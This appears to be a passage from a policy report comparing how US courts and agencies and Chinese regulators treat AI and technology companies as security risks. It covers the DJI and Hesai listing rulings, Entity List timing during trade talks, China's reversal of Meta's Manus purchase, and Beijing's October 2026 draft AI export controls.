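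DJI replied that the article showed only that it was eligible for the money. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving it. The law required only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept", and the judges gave "substantial deference" to the Pentagon's inferences. DJI's lawyers said in their brief that the company had never received help through the programme, but the judges would not treat a lawyer's assertion as a rebuttal. They also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said were in the same programme, because the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

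The judges were stricter about the Pentagon's explanation. Its report had a section on how DJI contributed to the Chinese defence industrial base, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. Friedman had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia wrote that a court can uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, since the blacked-out reasons might have nothing to do with the lawyers' arguments. He sent the case back so that Friedman could read the classified file. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

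A week earlier another judge in Washington, Chief Judge James Boasberg, had gone further and blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug research company that the Pentagon had added in June along with Alibaba. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that he found factual deficiencies in all three of the Pentagon's reasons. The Pentagon's published case against WuXi, much like its case against Alibaba, was based on indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with a defence industry agency and the Chinese military. The ruling shows that a judge may check whether a claimed affiliation is real, but it does not decide Alibaba's case, because the facts differ and the San Jose court does not have to follow it.

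### The right to answer before being listed

Four days after the DJI ruling, Hesai won its appeal on a different ground. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. Companies are "persons" under the Fifth Amendment, and the listing had damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it had hoped to win.

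DJI had also complained that it got no warning, and it lost. Its lawyers argued only that the stigma of being listed shut it out of its business, which was hard to show for a company that dominated the world market. They did not properly argue that the law made the company ineligible for government contracts, the point on which Hesai won.

The Pentagon said that giving notice posed a security risk because a company that knew it was about to be listed might spin off assets or hide its owners. That concern is reasonable for a small trading firm that could quickly disappear, but Garcia found it unconvincing for Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list for months. He left open whether the Pentagon could justify a surprise listing in another case by explaining the specific danger.

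The judges also refused to call the mistake harmless. Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered, but the court held that nobody could assume a reply would have made no difference. Five weeks later, a different panel of the same court excused the missing notice in Anthropic's case, which left the Chinese sensor company with a clearer right to be heard beforehand than the American AI developer. The panels may have differed because Hegseth had by then considered and rejected Anthropic's objections.

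Hesai's victory was modest in practice. The court sent the case back to the Pentagon but left the company on the list, and the Pentagon can list it again after reading the company's reply. Tencent and Baidu could make a similar claim if they sued.

The Entity List, which can cut a company off from chips, is harder to challenge than the Section 1260H list, so Zhipu would have much more trouble in court. The Section 1260H list covers only companies operating in the United States, which helps them claim constitutional rights there. A foreign company on the Entity List may have no American operations, in which case it generally has no such rights to claim. It also cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act as DJI and WuXi did.

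### Listings and the trade talks

Foreign policy is an official consideration for the Entity List. In the same rule that listed Zhipu, the committee removed three Indian nuclear bodies to support energy cooperation with India. But in 2025 and 2026 the talks with China seem to have affected when, and perhaps whether, the government listed companies that officials had already judged to be risks.

In 2025 the Entity List committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The Commerce Department then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, two sources said. Qi (2026), in a fuller summary for the Chinese site Guancha, cites a source who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid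 listing Chinese companies. By mid-June the department had added no one to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The approved companies included developers of AI models, but DeepSeek is the only one these accounts name.

The timing also raised suspicions that diplomacy had influenced the list. The Pentagon withdrew its February version when Trump was expected to travel to China and published the final one about three weeks after he had visited Beijing, according to *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to Chinese Military Groups Blacklist* (Fu, 2026). But officials may have been arguing about the contents as well as the date, since the February version left out CXMT and another Chinese memory chip maker, YMTC, and the June version restored both.

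One can read all this as ordinary discretion. China controls minerals that American weapons makers need, and it can retaliate. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported that Beijing answered the June list by restricting exports to ten American companies, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. An official could reasonably decide that listing DeepSeek this month was not worth losing a supply of magnets, especially since general export controls already limited the chips DeepSeek could buy. The Pentagon also eventually listed Alibaba, though doing so strained relations with China somewhat.

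On a less charitable reading, Washington uses the listings as leverage in trade talks. On 9 November the Commerce Department extended its suspension of the rule on listed companies' affiliates by two months. China extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on American firms by two months the same day, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) tied that decision to the latest round of trade talks. Two separate security reviews seem unlikely to have produced matching dates.

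Bargaining over the Entity List is easier to defend than bargaining over the Section 1260H list, because the Commerce Department may weigh foreign policy when it decides whom to restrict. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish the Section 1260H list every year and to name each company it determines to be a Chinese military company. Seventeen months passed between the last two lists, although the law does not allow the Pentagon to delay publication for a summit.

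The Commerce Department resumed additions to the Entity List on 23 November, adding Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any had done so. None of the seven is listed under China. Choosing them may have let officials restrict the supply of chips without naming a Chinese developer during the talks.

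## How China treats AI developers as a security matter

Chinese officials rely more on rules that apply to every company, whereas American officials usually name the AI companies they consider a risk. A developer must register before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, and may soon need a licence to send some kinds of AI technology abroad. The main exception came in April 2026, when Beijing ordered the American company Meta to give up an AI start-up it had bought.

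### Registration before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that only use a model internally. If a service could influence public opinion, as most general chatbots could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider must also uphold "core socialist values".

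"Security" here includes political security. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, found that controlling information was a central goal of the draft of these measures and of earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on how the rules help industry. She argued that they offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly give companies information about what the government wants and help coordinate them. Both accounts can be right, since a developer that knows which answers will get it into trouble can launch a model with less fear. The rules also help explain the political slant that American testers found in DeepSeek's models.

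An American developer would have to go through the same process and answer to the regulator for its model's output about Chinese politics. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The leading American developers do not offer their models in China anyway, so Beijing can keep their chatbots off the market without designating any developer a security risk.

Chinese financial regulators are drafting guidelines that would make banks and insurers file "external model deployments" with the Cyberspace Administration, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*. China still has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature put one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

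### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that independently carry out tasks such as market research or coding. Its founders started the company in Wuhan and Beijing. Chinese state media called it the next DeepSeek after it launched its agent in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

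On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it was assessing Meta's deal to acquire Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

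The commission gave no explanation. Lawyers identified the legal ground from the office that issued the order, which handles reviews under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures of 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's guide to the case, explains these rules. A foreign investor must report a deal in advance if the deal would give it control of a business in a sensitive sector, such as "key technologies" or important internet services. Material influence over the company's technology can be enough to count as control. Officials then have up to 105 working days, or longer in special circumstances, to clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.

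Chinese regulators can also review a deal that nobody reported to them. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the Manus case was the first time they had used the measures to reverse a completed deal. By then Meta had integrated Manus into its business. The commission can order Meta to hand back the company, but it cannot undo what Meta's engineers learned in the four months Meta owned it.

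O'Melveny also explains that officials probably chose this law because its security review let them undo a change of ownership quickly and without publishing their reasons. They had looked at export controls and data rules, but neither would have let them undo the change. A competition review would have taken a long time, and the regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons.

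Zhou's explanation of the decision is therefore informed guesswork. He thinks officials worried about losing agent technology developed in China, about data on Chinese users, and about a company that seemed to have moved to Singapore to escape Chinese rules. He thinks they worried most that the sale would strengthen an American rival in a strategic industry. If he is right, Beijing was mostly protecting its position in AI. Governments often use investment screening for this purpose, but it involves a looser meaning of "security" than preventing sabotage or spying.

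China's authority over the deal is also debatable. The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and Manus was by then a Singapore company that had shut its Chinese operations. Beijing's best argument is that the technology and the founders came from China and had left only months earlier, and that any start-up could otherwise avoid review by moving its head office. Meta told MLex that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

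### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to their Notice No. 48 (2026), 23 of the technologies concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

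The ministry explained the AI rules in answers to reporters' questions, published the same day. The table combines those answers with extracts from the draft reported by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) and by ChinaTechNews in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

| What the company wants to export or do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
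| AI that writes and mutates malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Banned |
| AI that helps find software flaws; models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Licence needed |
| Install a restricted model on systems abroad | Licence needed, but automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
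| Publish restricted AI technology as open source, or use it in joint research abroad | Automatic licence |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence |
| Share technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The two open-source rows separate models that are already published from future ones. The controls should not apply to the weights of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai has already published them. A future model that used restricted technology would need a licence before its developer could publish it. The ministry says it would grant such licences essentially on filing, so the burden would be light as long as it kept that promise. But the requirement would let officials hold up a release if they came to regret how freely Chinese companies give their models away.

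The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Brazil sends questions to a model in Hangzhou, the customer receives answers but the model stays in China, so under this test no restricted technology has moved. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in its June order to Anthropic. The Chinese draft is closer than that order to how American export lawyers had understood US law.

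The draft could have been stricter. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The ministry has said only that it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. Chinese developers earn money by selling access abroad, so they had an obvious reason to argue for leaving that restriction out.

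### The ministry's reasons

The ministry's main reason is safety. It said that AI able to write malicious code could be used to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would endanger China and other countries if criminals or hostile groups obtained it. Chinese officials had seen what Anthropic's Mythos could do, and AsiaOne reported that this worried them.

This explains the outright ban on malicious-code technology well, but the rest of the draft less well. A foreign hacker could still use a restricted flaw-finding model through its programming interface without the developer needing an export licence, and the ministry offers automatic licences for open-source releases, which nobody can recall once they are out. Those choices make more sense if officials mainly want to stop foreign companies from acquiring the technology itself. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times'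 *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) came close to saying this when they said that China now exports technology as well as importing it and needs to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The solar and gene therapy items also fit that explanation.

### Registering before the rules are final

The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft, and the ministry had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. But a registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the commerce ministry's website, and this includes exports that were already under way. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report the recipient, destination country, intended use and approximate price.

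The duty applies when a company sells its technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The rule on foreign control would cover a sale like that of Manus if the company were still in China and its technology were on the list, and officials would learn of the sale beforehand.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote on 22 October that both had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and according to the article reprinted by ChinaTechNews, the post had not been independently verified. If the wording is accurate, registration already works somewhat like a permit, although under the official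 notice companies are asked only to supply information.

### Is China answering American restrictions?

China answered the Pentagon's June list with its own export restrictions, but officials did not present the October draft as a reply to the United States. The ministry called the draft routine work of a kind it has done since 2001, and said it was not aimed at "any particular country, region or entity". It argued that every major economy now controls exports of sensitive technology and that China was following normal international practice.

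Much of this is true. An American official who defends the chip controls and the Entity List can hardly object in principle when China requires export licenses for its own technology.

But American restrictions do not explain everything Beijing has done. Its registration rules for chatbots serve domestic political control and would probably exist without American chip controls. In the Manus case, officials reversed a private sale that the founders had wanted, which hurt Chinese entrepreneurs as well as Meta. O'Melveny thought both governments were using regulation to gain an advantage in AI and called the timing of the Manus order "hardly accidental". Even so, in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

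### Reasons, objections and courts

China handled the October draft more openly than the United States handled its June export order. The Chinese ministries published the list of technologies, explained their reasons, and gave the public 30 days to object, while Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was private and took effect immediately. However, China's registration requirement began before anyone outside the earlier private consultations could comment on it.

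Decisions about a single company are handled differently. China gave Meta no hearing and only a one-sentence decision. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic without a hearing, but it soon gave its reasons, and Anthropic could challenge the designation in court, as Hesai and Alibaba have challenged their listings. American export orders are much harder to challenge.

Meta has fewer options in China. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes a lawful security review decision final, which appears to rule out an appeal to a Chinese court. Meta would probably have to negotiate any "appropriate resolution" with the officials who issued the order.
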